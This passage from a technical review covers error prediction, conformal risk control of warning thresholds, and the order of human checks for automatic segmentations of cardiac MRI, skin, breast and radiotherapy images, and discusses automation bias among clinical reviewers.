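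Software can instead predict the quality of the outline itself. In *Radiomics-Based Quality Control System for Automatic Cardiac Segmentation*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained models to estimate the Dice score of each heart structure from at most 12 numerical features of the outlined part of the image. To get enough bad outlines to train these models, they used versions of their segmentation networks saved before the networks had finished training.

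The predicted score for a single slice differed from the real score by an average of 0.021 for left ventricular blood, 0.032 for muscle and 0.060 for the right ventricle. For the whole stack, the average differences were 0.011, 0.017 and 0.027. The researchers used only end-diastolic images, and a cardiologist had removed poor images from their largest collection, so routine scans could be harder to score.

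A score for the whole stack is too coarse to reveal some of the errors described earlier. Missing the apical slice of the ten-slice heart lowers its pooled Dice score by about 0.01, which is no more than the typical prediction error. A score for each slice is more useful, but it doesn't show which part of the outline to fix. The method also relies on features of the outlined region, so it has nothing to measure in a slice that the software wrongly left empty.

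### Learned error maps

A learned error map comes from a second network trained on the errors of a segmentation network. In *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026) built such maps for two collections of two-dimensional images: 2,594 close-up photographs of skin lesions and 780 breast ultrasound images. The segmentation network labelled each pixel as lesion or background.

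The error-map network estimates the probability that each pixel is labelled incorrectly. A pixel counts as an error if its label differs from the reference, whether the software missed part of the lesion or marked healthy tissue as lesion. The network uses the image, the lesion probabilities, the outline and each pixel's distance from the outline.

The researchers could not train the error-map network on outlines of the segmentation network's own training images, because a network makes unrealistically few mistakes on images it was trained on. Instead, they split the images into five parts, trained a segmentation network on four of them and ran it on the fifth. They repeated this for each part, so that every image had an outline from a network that had not been trained on it. They then trained the error-map network on those outlines.

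Paul and colleagues divided each 256-by-256-pixel image into two regions to test whether a map finds errors other than slightly misplaced borders. The boundary band contains every pixel within five pixels of the software's outline. The remainder is everything else, including the middle of the lesion and the distant background, or the whole image if the software draws no outline. The table shows the percentage of wrong pixels in the remainder that each method flagged when it was set to flag exactly 10% of every image.

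| Method | Skin | Breast |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 21.4 | 15.2 |
| Test-time augmentation | 23.6 | 16.9 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 26.8 | 20.4 |
| Learned error map, using only a 5 × 5 pixel neighbourhood | 33.1 | 24.8 |
| Learned error map, using the whole image | 52.6 | 42.9 |

These results support the objection to uncertainty maps. Most of the 10% flagged by entropy was on the outline, and an ensemble was only a little better. The large improvement came when the error-map network was given the whole image. A missed part of a lesion can look unremarkable up close.

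Even the best map left about half of the distant errors unflagged at this setting. In one of the worst cases, the segmentation network missed a small lesion completely, and the error map flagged it only weakly. In another, the network confidently marked healthy tissue far from the lesion as part of a lesion, and the map flagged the edge of that false region but not its middle.

### Setting the warning threshold

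An error map gives each pixel a probability that its label is wrong, and the software shows a warning where that probability exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold marks more of the errors but also covers more of the image with warnings. Developers often set the threshold by hand, without knowing how many errors reviewers will then miss.

Conformal risk control sets the threshold from a separate group of labelled images, called calibration images. The quantity it controls here is the missed-error fraction:

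> Missed-error fraction = wrong pixels without a warning ÷ all wrong pixels

Images with no wrong pixels are left out of the calculation, since they would make the average look better than it is. The method then has three steps:

1. For each possible threshold, calculate the missed-error fraction in every calibration image.
2. Add the fractions together, add 1, and divide by the number of images plus 1.
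3. Choose the highest threshold, and so the fewest warnings, for which the result is no greater than the target.

With n calibration images, the condition is

> (sum of the n missed-error fractions + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target

The added 1 stands for the next patient's image. Its missed-error fraction is unknown, so the rule assumes the worst possible value, which is 1. With 100 calibration images and a target of 20%, the sum can be at most

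> 0.20 × 101 − 1 = 19.2

The average over the calibration images must therefore be at most 19.2%, slightly stricter than the target. With 49 images the limit is 18.4%. With four images it is zero, so the threshold must be low enough to flag every error in all four. With fewer than four, no threshold can meet the limit, so the software flags everything.

This small safety margin mattered for the breast images, where only 49 calibration images had errors in the remainder. Paul and colleagues redivided the calibration and test images 500 times. The missed-error fraction in the remainder averaged 21.4% without the added 1, which was above the target, and 19.3% with it.

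The guarantee applies to the average over many images and many possible calibration groups. It depends on the new images coming from the same source as the calibration images. In a single image, the warnings may miss far more than 20% of the errors. The average share of errors missed in one group of test images can also exceed 20%, as it did in 41% of the redivisions for skin and 43% for breast.

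Paul and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that limits how many individual images exceed the target. For each part of the image, no more than 5% of the images with errors in that part could have a missed-error fraction above 20%. Meeting this rule required flagging an average of 23.7% of each skin image and 38.6% of each breast image. They consider the breast figure probably too high for people reviewing those images.

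The calibration works with any error map, but with a poor map more of the image must be flagged to meet the same target. When the researchers swapped their map for one that used only the 5 × 5 pixel neighbourhood, the flagged share of the skin images rose from 11.4% to 17.8%. A vendor's claim that its warnings miss no more than 20% of errors is therefore of little use unless the vendor also states how much of the image the warnings cover.

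### One target for the whole image can mislead

Most wrong pixels lie close to the outline, where small differences in the border add up. Suppose an image has 900 wrong pixels near the outline and 100 far from it. The software's warnings cover 850 of the near ones and 20 of the far ones.

| Errors | Total | Flagged | Missed | Missed-error fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the outline | 900 | 850 | 50 | 5.6% |
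| Far from the outline | 100 | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 870 | 130 | 13% |

The overall figure easily meets a 20% target, but the warnings miss four-fifths of the distant errors. These are often the more serious errors, such as a missed part of a lesion, and a reviewer who follows the outline by eye is least likely to find them.

Paul and colleagues avoided this by setting separate thresholds for the boundary band and the rest, each with its own 20% target. The table compares their results with those of a single threshold. All values are percentages, and the error rows are averages over the test images that had that kind of error.

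| Result | Skin, one threshold | Skin, two thresholds | Breast, one threshold | Breast, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors missed | 18.1 | 19.0 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
| Errors missed near the outline | 13.7 | 18.8 | 11.8 | 17.6 |
| Errors missed far from the outline | 31.8 | 19.3 | 36.4 | 20.9 |
| Average share of the image flagged | 9.8 | 11.4 | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Flagged share exceeded in 5% of images | 19.6 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 38.5 |

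With a single threshold, the software met the overall target mainly by flagging errors near the outline. Using separate thresholds for pixels near the outline and pixels farther away shifted some of the flagging to the distant pixels. On the skin images, the software flagged a pixel near the outline if its estimated chance of being wrong was at least 26%, but flagged a distant pixel at only 12%. The 20.9% result for the breast images is slightly over the target, but only 52 test images had distant errors, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

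The improvement did not come only from flagging a larger area. When Paul and colleagues flagged the same number of pixels in each image, choosing only those with the highest estimated risk, they still missed 28.4% of distant errors on the skin images and 26.2% on the breast images.

The researchers also counted missed lesion patches of at least 25 pixels. Using two thresholds raised the share of these patches that the software flagged from 72.2% to 81.8% for skin and from 61.1% to 76.3% for breast. A patch counted as flagged if the warning covered at least a tenth of it, which the researchers assumed would be enough to draw the reviewer's attention. When they required the warning to cover at least half of the patch, the shares with two thresholds fell to 53.7% for skin and 46.9% for breast.

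The extra warnings add to the reviewer's work. In one breast image out of twenty, the reviewer would have to inspect more than 38.5% of the picture, and much of the flagged area would be correct. Lowering the target to 10% would raise the average flagged share to 18.9% for skin and 30.9% for breast. The study did not test how reviewers used the warnings, so it can't show whether they save time or lead to more corrections.

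#### Applying the method to heart scans

The researchers studied only two-dimensional images with one structure to outline, and they note that three-dimensional scans would need new groups. The existing groups would not suit a short-axis stack, for example. If the software wrongly leaves a basal slice empty, the slice has no outline, so every missed pixel belongs to the remainder. But if it draws a false outline around the atrium, much of the error falls inside the boundary band.

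Suppose the false outline is a circle with a radius of 20 mm and the pixels are 1.8 mm wide. A band of five pixels reaches 9 mm into the circle, leaving a central disc with a radius of 11 mm. That disc contains only

> 11² ÷ 20² ≈ 30%

of the wrongly labelled area. The other 70% would count as error near the outline, although the entire outline is wrong. For the heart, it might make more sense to set a separate target for slice decision errors, so that many small border errors could not hide them.

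### Moving to another hospital

Paul and colleagues next applied the skin software to PH², a collection of 200 images from another source, without changing its thresholds. The warnings missed an average of 21.4% of errors near the outline and 26.2% of distant ones, both above the 20% target. The segmentation network tended to draw the PH² lesions too small, which probably created more distant errors than in the calibration images.

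The researchers then randomly split the PH² images into two sets of 100, using one to set new thresholds and the other to test them. They did this 100 times. On average, the warnings now missed 19.1% of errors near the outline and 19.3% of distant ones, while the flagged share of the image rose from 13.9% to 16.2%. In 41 of the splits, the warnings still missed more than 20% of distant errors.

This suggests that a hospital could adapt such software without retraining either network, although an expert would first have to outline the local calibration images. One hundred images may not be enough elsewhere, because what matters is how many of them contain distant errors. A typical PH² calibration group had about 59 such images, but a hospital whose software rarely makes distant errors would need a larger group to find enough of them.

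New thresholds don't improve the error map. If the map gives a missed lesion almost no chance of being an error, the lesion would be flagged only at a threshold so low that much of the image was flagged too. Paul and colleagues also describe a study of CT scans in which separate guarantees for each organ, calibrated at one site, failed for most organs at another. A hospital would therefore have reason to recalibrate after changing its scanner or protocol. It would also have to recalibrate after any update to the segmentation software, because a new version makes different errors.

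### From a warning to a correction in three dimensions

An, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MISeg-Agent*, combined error prediction with correction on three-dimensional CT scans. Their system works on one structure at a time, such as the liver, pancreas or aorta:

1. It chooses an existing segmentation program that suits the organ and draws a first outline.
2. An error-map network estimates, for every voxel, whether the outline is correct, misses tissue or includes too much.
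3. The system places a point in each suspicious region and recommends the slice through that point for review. A positive point means that tissue should be added there, and a negative point means that it should be removed.
4. It tests each point with nnInteractive, a program that redraws a three-dimensional outline in response to such points. It compares the result with the current outline and with what nnInteractive would draw without the point.
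5. The user accepts, moves or rejects the points, previews their combined effect, and decides whether to keep the new outline. The system then searches the new outline for errors again.

The testing step exists because a correction can do more harm than good. For example, a positive point meant to recover a missing piece of an organ can make the outline spill into a neighbouring organ. On 120 test scans, the first outlines had an average Dice score of 0.927. When the researchers applied all the suggested points (an average of 18.6 per scan) without testing them, the score fell to 0.701. Applying only the points that passed the automatic tests gave 0.892, which was still lower than the score of the first outlines.

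Human review improved the outlines. A postdoctoral researcher, a doctoral student and an undergraduate each used the system on all 120 scans, and their final outlines averaged 0.943. They rejected suggestions about twice as often as they accepted them, and they confirmed about six of the 256 slices in each scan. They spent an average of 35 seconds reviewing and editing each scan. That time excludes the rest of the annotation process, and the researchers did not run a controlled test of speed.

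An and colleagues also compared their system with a person correcting the outlines in nnInteractive without error maps or suggested points. Both methods started from the same outlines and used the same number of points. The average Dice score was 0.938 with the system and 0.898 without it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the error maps and how much from testing the points.

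The 0.898 is also lower than the 0.927 that the researchers report for the first outlines on 120 scans. If both experiments started from the same outlines, people working without help made the average outline worse, and the system improved it by only about 0.01. The undergraduate's final outlines averaged 0.925 in the main test, which would mean no improvement.

An and colleagues trained three versions of the error-map network, each on the mistakes of a different segmentation program. The version trained on the least accurate program found errors best, with an average Dice overlap of 0.65 between predicted and real errors, compared with 0.55 and 0.56 for the other two. This may be because a less accurate program provides more and larger errors to learn from, but the researchers did not establish the reason.

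The error maps became less reliable as the outlines improved, because the remaining errors were smaller. The automatic tests partly depend on the same maps, so a mistake in a map can also make a bad correction look good. When the system has no more points to suggest, the outline may still contain errors, so the user has to decide whether to keep looking.

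## What reviewers change, and which checks matter most

Knowing where an outline is likely to be wrong helps only if the clinician corrects it and the correction changes a measurement or a treatment. Researchers have studied both conditions, though more often in radiotherapy than in heart imaging.

### Correcting one basal slice

*Towards automatic classification of cardiovascular magnetic resonance Task Force Criteria* reports how much one correction per scan can achieve. Researchers in Utrecht studied people suspected of having arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy, an inherited disease that weakens the right ventricle and can cause dangerous heart rhythms. They trained a network on scans of 70 people and tested it on 157 others. The network outlined the blood pools of both ventricles but not the muscle. The table shows where it mislabeled voxels.

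| Position | Left ventricle | Right ventricle |
|---|---|---|
| Most basal slice | 18.3% | 30.7% |
| All midventricular slices | 70% | 61% |
| Apical slice | 7.5% | 5.4% |
| Slices above the base or below the apex | 4.2% | 2.9% |

Averaged over the two ventricles, the most basal slice contained 24.5% of the wrong voxels and the apical slice 6.5%. The middle slices together contained most of them because there are more middle slices. In a heart with eight middle slices, each would have about 9% of the wrong voxels in the left ventricle and 8% of those in the right. The basal slice would then have twice as many wrong voxels as a typical middle slice in the left ventricle, and four times as many in the right.

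The researchers then replaced the network's outlines on the most basal slice with the manual ones and kept the rest. The table shows volume and ejection fraction errors as averages with standard deviations, and a minus sign means the software's value was too low.

| Measure | Automatic | Basal slice replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle, Dice at end-diastole | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Left ventricle, Dice at end-systole | 0.93 | 0.95 |
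| Right ventricle, Dice at end-diastole | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Right ventricle, Dice at end-systole | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Left ventricle, error in end-diastolic volume (ml) | −4.6 ± 6.1 | −4.4 ± 4.1 |
| Right ventricle, error in end-diastolic volume (ml) | −9.9 ± 13.9 | −5.5 ± 9.6 |
| Left ventricle, error in ejection fraction (points) | +2.4 ± 3.6 | +1.4 ± 2.1 |
| Right ventricle, error in ejection fraction (points) | +1.4 ± 4.7 | +0.9 ± 3.9 |

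In the left ventricle, the replacement hardly changed the average error in end-diastolic volume but reduced its standard deviation by a third. The basal slice therefore caused much of the variation in error between patients, while slightly tight outlines in the other slices probably caused most of the bias. In the right ventricle, the replacement also removed about half of the bias.

The correction also affected diagnosis. The MRI criteria for this disease combine abnormal movement of the right ventricular wall with cut-offs for the ventricle's volume or ejection fraction. A radiologist judged the wall movement by eye in every case, so only the volume and ejection fraction were measured automatically. Uncorrected automatic measurements put 149 of the 157 people in the same category as manual measurements did, and replacing the basal slice raised this to 156. These figures make the software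 look better than it is, because 130 people met no criterion, and a program that put everyone in that category would have been right 83% of the time.

The one remaining error was in a woman whose right ventricular volume, divided by her body surface area, was 102 ml/m² by hand and 97 ml/m² by software, on either side of the 100 ml/m² cut-off for the major criterion in women. Her basal slice already had the manual outline, so the difference must have come from other slices, and checking only the base is not enough for a patient this close to a cut-off.

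Nobody reviewed the outlines in this experiment. The researchers took the replacement from the same manual outlines they used to score the result, so it was correct by definition. A clinician might correct the slice differently and improve the result less, as happened with the flagged squares in the study by Sander and colleagues. The Utrecht researchers estimate that correcting one slice would take about 2 minutes, compared with 25 minutes for outlining both ventricles by hand, but they did not time the correction.

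### Errors that change a radiation dose

In radiotherapy, the effect of an outlining error depends on its distance from the tumour. The treatment plan delivers a high dose to the target, and the dose falls steeply in the surrounding tissue, so an error far from the target may lie where the dose is low.

Magallon-Baro, Milder and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Using Unedited CT-Based DIR-Propagated Autocontours on Online ART*, tested the effect of planning treatment with unedited automatic outlines on 98 daily CT scans from 35 patients with pancreatic cancer. Two commercial programs transferred the outlines of the stomach, duodenum and bowel from an earlier planning scan to each daily scan. They relied on image registration, which warps one scan to match another, rather than a trained network. The researchers used the unedited outlines to make a new treatment plan for each day, then measured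 the dose to the organs as an oncologist had outlined them. The dose limit allowed at most 0.5 cm³ of each organ to receive 35 gray (Gy) or more.

| Plan | Scans on which the plan met the limits for all three organs |
|---|---|
| Original plan, not adapted to the day's anatomy | 29% |
| New plan from the first program's outlines | 64% |
| New plan from the second program's outlines | 56% |
| New plan from manual outlines | 93% |

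The unedited outlines were therefore much better than no adaptation, but correcting them could still have prevented many breaches.

Magallon-Baro and colleagues compared the volume errors in plans that met the limits with those in plans that breached them. Within 1.5 cm of the target, the first program's duodenum outlines had a median error of +0.2 cm³ in plans that met the limit and −2.9 cm³ in plans that did not. If an outline leaves out part of an organ near the target, the planning software has no instruction to protect that part. Between 1.5 and 3 cm from the target, the median errors were nearly the same, at −0.1 and +0.2 cm³.

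In the same comparison, differences were significant close to the target for all three organs and both programs, but not further out. However, the first program's stomach outlines in the outer ring were typically 17.9 cm³ too small in plans that breached the limit and 1.9 cm³ too small in the others. The errors varied too much for this difference to be significant, so the study doesn't prove that errors beyond 1.5 cm are harmless. The researchers say the exact distance needs more research and will depend on the treatment.

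Some departments already limit corrections by distance. In *Varian ethos online adaptive radiotherapy for prostate cancer* (Byrne, Archibald‐Heeren and colleagues, 2021), staff simulating treatments skipped corrections smaller than 2 mm and corrections to certain organs more than 3 cm from the target. They did not apply this rule to the bladder and rectum, or to the prostate and seminal vesicles if the patient still had them. The system uses those outlines to position the target, so an error in one of them can cause an error in the target. The study did not test whether the skipped corrections would have mattered.

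*Dosimetric impact of contour editing on CT and MRI deep‐learning autosegmentation* (Alzahrani, Henry and colleagues, 2024) examined organs in and around the brain. The researchers did the editing before training, tidying the outlines that some of their five networks learned from. This made no significant difference to the dose except in one eye socket.

In their results, overlap was also a poor predictor of the effect on dose. The correlation between the Dice score and the change in dose was between −0.30 and −0.40 for every network, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and with only nine or ten test patients, their strength is uncertain. In one example, an error in the brainstem outline changed the measured dose by 4.1 Gy because it lay where the dose fell steeply. Another network's error, in an area of nearly uniform dose, changed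 the measured dose by only 0.4 Gy. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that reviewers prioritize organs that are often badly outlined and likely to be near a steep change in dose. *A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction for efficient review* similarly uses a predicted dose to guide the review of brain outlines.

### How far reviewers follow the outline they see

A reviewer who looks at the right place may still leave an error there. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, tested how much the starting outline affects the corrected one. Thirteen physicians in Essen corrected outlines of the treatment target on scans of patients with bladder cancer. Each physician did this for the same ten treatment sessions three times within three months, starting from a different method's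 outline each time without knowing which method had produced it. Two of the methods used image registration guided by an AI program's outlines of the bladder and rectum. The third copied the earlier target outline onto the new scan.

The researchers measured the results on 13 small patches of the target's surface where the two registration methods differed by more than 5 mm. Each patch lay near a landmark, such as the edge of a bone, so the researchers could work out its correct position.

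With 13 physicians and 13 patches, there were 169 comparisons between the two registration methods. In 151 of them (89%), the outline that started further from the correct position was also further away after correction. If the starting outline had made no difference, this would have happened in about half. The physicians did notice some of the difference, since they moved the worse outline further in 119 comparisons. On average, though, most of the error remained:

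> Error after correction ≈ 0.7 × error before correction

An outline that started 10 mm off would typically still be 7 mm off after a physician's changes. The share of the error that remained ranged from 43% for the most effective physician to 103% for the least effective, whose changes did not reduce the error overall. Physicians with at least two years of outlining experience left 12 to 13 percentage points less of the error than those with less experience.

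Combining the physicians' corrected outlines into a consensus still left about 62% of the starting error. When experts create reference segmentations by editing automatic outlines, they may agree with one another partly because they all kept the same mistake.

Guberina and colleagues studied one hospital and chose patches with unusually large errors. Their target is also harder to judge than an organ because it includes tissue that may contain invisible cancer, so its border doesn't always follow anatomy. Most borders in the middle of the heart are easier to see, but the one between the ventricle and the atrium is more comparable because a reader may have to infer it from another image. It is also unclear from the study whether the physicians overlooked the remaining errors or accepted them.

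In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two oncologists outlined the prostate by hand and, two months later, edited a commercial program's outlines of the same patients. The researchers compared both sets of outlines with a consensus that three experts had drawn.

| Prostate outlines compared | Dice score |
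|---|---|
| Unedited software and consensus | 0.74 |
| First oncologist's manual outlines and consensus | 0.85 |
| First oncologist's edited outlines and consensus | 0.81 |
| Second oncologist's manual outlines and consensus | 0.83 |
| Second oncologist's edited outlines and consensus | 0.80 |
| The two oncologists' manual outlines | 0.78 |
| The two oncologists' edited outlines | 0.89 |

Editing improved the software's outlines, but both oncologists had done better drawing their own by hand. They agreed more closely with each other when they edited, so closer agreement between reviewers who start from the same outline is not evidence that their outlines are more accurate. For the bladder and hip bones, which the software outlined well, the edited outlines overlapped with the consensus about as well as the manual ones or slightly better.

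Arjmandi and colleagues offer two explanations. The oncologists may have relied too heavily on the software, which psychologists call automation bias. Or they may have deliberately accepted outlines they considered good enough. The second explanation has some support, because treatment plans made from the edited outlines met the hospital's dose criteria. The study had only two oncologists, and they always drew the manual outlines first.

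Studies of diagnosis show that wrong answers from software have a similar influence. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in brain arteries. When the software falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without the false mark.

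*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave less protection. When the supposed AI system suggested a wrong category, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Neither study tested outlines, but choosing a basal slice is also a yes-or-no decision, and a reviewer may take a slice with no outline as a sign that the ventricle is not there.

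Reviewing automatic outlines still saves time. *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring* reports that outlining organs in the head and neck took a median of 55 minutes by hand, while checking and adjusting automatic outlines took 17. Including processing time, the total fell by about half. These times don't show whether reviewers caught the errors, which researchers can measure by planting errors on purpose. For *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) put wrong prescriptions or safety margins into 5 of 20 automated radiotherapy plans and asked five physicists to review them. A heart study could use the same design by deleting a basal outline in some patients and adding one around the atrium in others.

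### A priority rule

A reviewer with limited time should first check the places where an error is likely, large and able to change a decision. As a rough rule:

> Priority = chance of an error × its effect on the measurement × weight for closeness to a treatment threshold

The average absolute error per slice combines the first two factors. If a program is off by 10 ml on one basal slice in five and exactly right on the rest, the average error is 2 ml. The table applies the averages from the Berlin networks to a stack of ten slices.

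| Position | Slices | Average error per slice | Total | Share of all error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basal | 1 | 4.2 ml | 4.2 ml | 34% |
| Midventricular | 8 | 0.9 ml | 7.2 ml | 59% |
| Apical | 1 | 0.9 ml | 0.9 ml | 7% |
| All | 10 | | 12.3 ml | 100% |

The basal slice accounts for about a third of the error but only a tenth of the slices, so reviewers should check it first, even though the middle slices contain more error in total. The Utrecht results give the same order, although they are based on counts of wrong voxels and come from a different hospital and segmentation network.

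These averages pool several structures, so the proportions for the left ventricular blood pool alone could differ. They also ignore whether an outline was too large or too small, which determines how much the errors in the middle matter. If all eight middle slices are 0.9 ml too small, the volume is 7.2 ml too small, and the middle matters more than the base. If the errors go in random directions, they partly cancel and typically leave a net error of about

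> 0.9 × √8 ≈ 2.5 ml

which is less than the average error of the one basal slice. A hospital therefore needs to know its software's bias in the middle slices, which a reviewer can't easily tell from a single scan.

The third factor depends on the patient. Suppose the software reports an end-diastolic volume of 200 ml and an end-systolic volume of 126 ml, which gives an ejection fraction of 37%. If it missed a basal slice of 10 ml at end-systole, the true value is

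> (200 − 136) ÷ 200 = 32%

which is on the other side of the 35% cut-off for implanting a defibrillator. In a heart with volumes of 150 and 60 ml, the same error would change the ejection fraction more, from a reported 60% to a true 53%, but this would not affect that decision.

One simple way to apply the weight is to look harder at any result that is closer to a cut-off than the usual variation between readings. In their 2025 study, Hadler and colleagues allowed ±5.3 percentage points for the left ventricular ejection fraction. By that standard, a reported 37% needs a closer look, but 60% does not. Alzahrani and colleagues similarly judged changes in dose to several brain organs partly by how far the dose was from its limit.

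### An order of checks for a heart scan

Applying the rule to a short-axis stack gives four checks. The table separates what studies have found from what is still assumed.

| Check | Direct evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scroll through the whole stack at both moments and look for missing or absurd outlines | Vendor software sometimes skipped good middle slices or failed on most of a scan | A quick look is enough to notice such failures |
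| 2. Compare the basal slices of both ventricles at end-diastole and end-systole with the long-axis views | Errors per slice are largest at the base, and replacing one basal slice improved volumes and diagnosis | A clinician's correction would help nearly as much as the reference outline did |
| 3. If muscle mass matters, check the muscle's thickness in the middle slices | Some vendor software drew the muscle too thick there | The excess is large enough to see |
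| 4. Check the apex | Outlines often fit poorly, but the errors are only small in millilitres | Leaving the apex until last does little harm |

The first check comes before the base because it takes little time and because a whole-case failure, though rare, can make every measurement meaningless. The full order is an inference from separate studies, and a hospital could test it by deliberately adding errors to segmentations.

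At the base of the heart, the reviewer could use the long-axis view to decide where the ventricle ends before displaying the software's outline. The bladder study suggests that this might reduce the software's influence on the reviewer's decision, though the study did not test hiding the outline. The reviewer should still judge the two moments together and check the shape of the right ventricular outline.

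The third check has a limit. The excess muscle that cvi42 drew on the average middle slice in the vendor comparison was 1.0 cm². Around a blood pool with a radius of 25 mm, that makes the wall thicker by only

> 100 mm² ÷ (2 × π × 25 mm) ≈ 0.6 mm

or about a third of a pixel in those scans. Nobody could reliably see that by eye, even though it adds up to nearly 6 g over eight slices. Looking at the muscle can reveal gaps, fragments or an obviously thick ring, but a small, steady bias has to be measured on a local sample.

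Some patients' scans should be checked in a different order. If the ejection fraction or volume is close to a cut-off, the reviewer should also check the borders in the middle slices, as the case of the woman in the Utrecht study shows. If the clinician wants to measure the wall near the tip of the heart, the reviewer should check the apex earlier. The reviewer can also use warnings from error-predicting software to decide which slices to check sooner, but a slice without a warning may still be wrong.

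### What professional guidance recommends

In *ESR Essentials*, Chupetlovska, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2025) give recommendations on segmentation for the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics. They warn that high workloads, time pressure and complex tasks make automation bias more likely, especially among inexperienced radiologists. For AI-assisted segmentation, they recommend a quality control system that tracks accuracy, for example with the Dice score, and the time radiologists spend adjusting the segmentations.

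These two measures describe how the software performs over many patients, whereas the order of checks above is for a single scan.

Adjustment time can be misleading on its own. If it falls from four minutes to two after an update, the software may have improved, or the reviewers may have started to trust it too much. A Dice score for the whole stack might not reveal the difference. A hospital could also record which slices reviewers add, delete or redraw, separately for each ventricle and point in the cardiac cycle. If reviewers stopped changing basal slices after the update, the hospital could check whether the errors had disappeared by comparing the software's outlines with those drawn by an expert who had not seen them.
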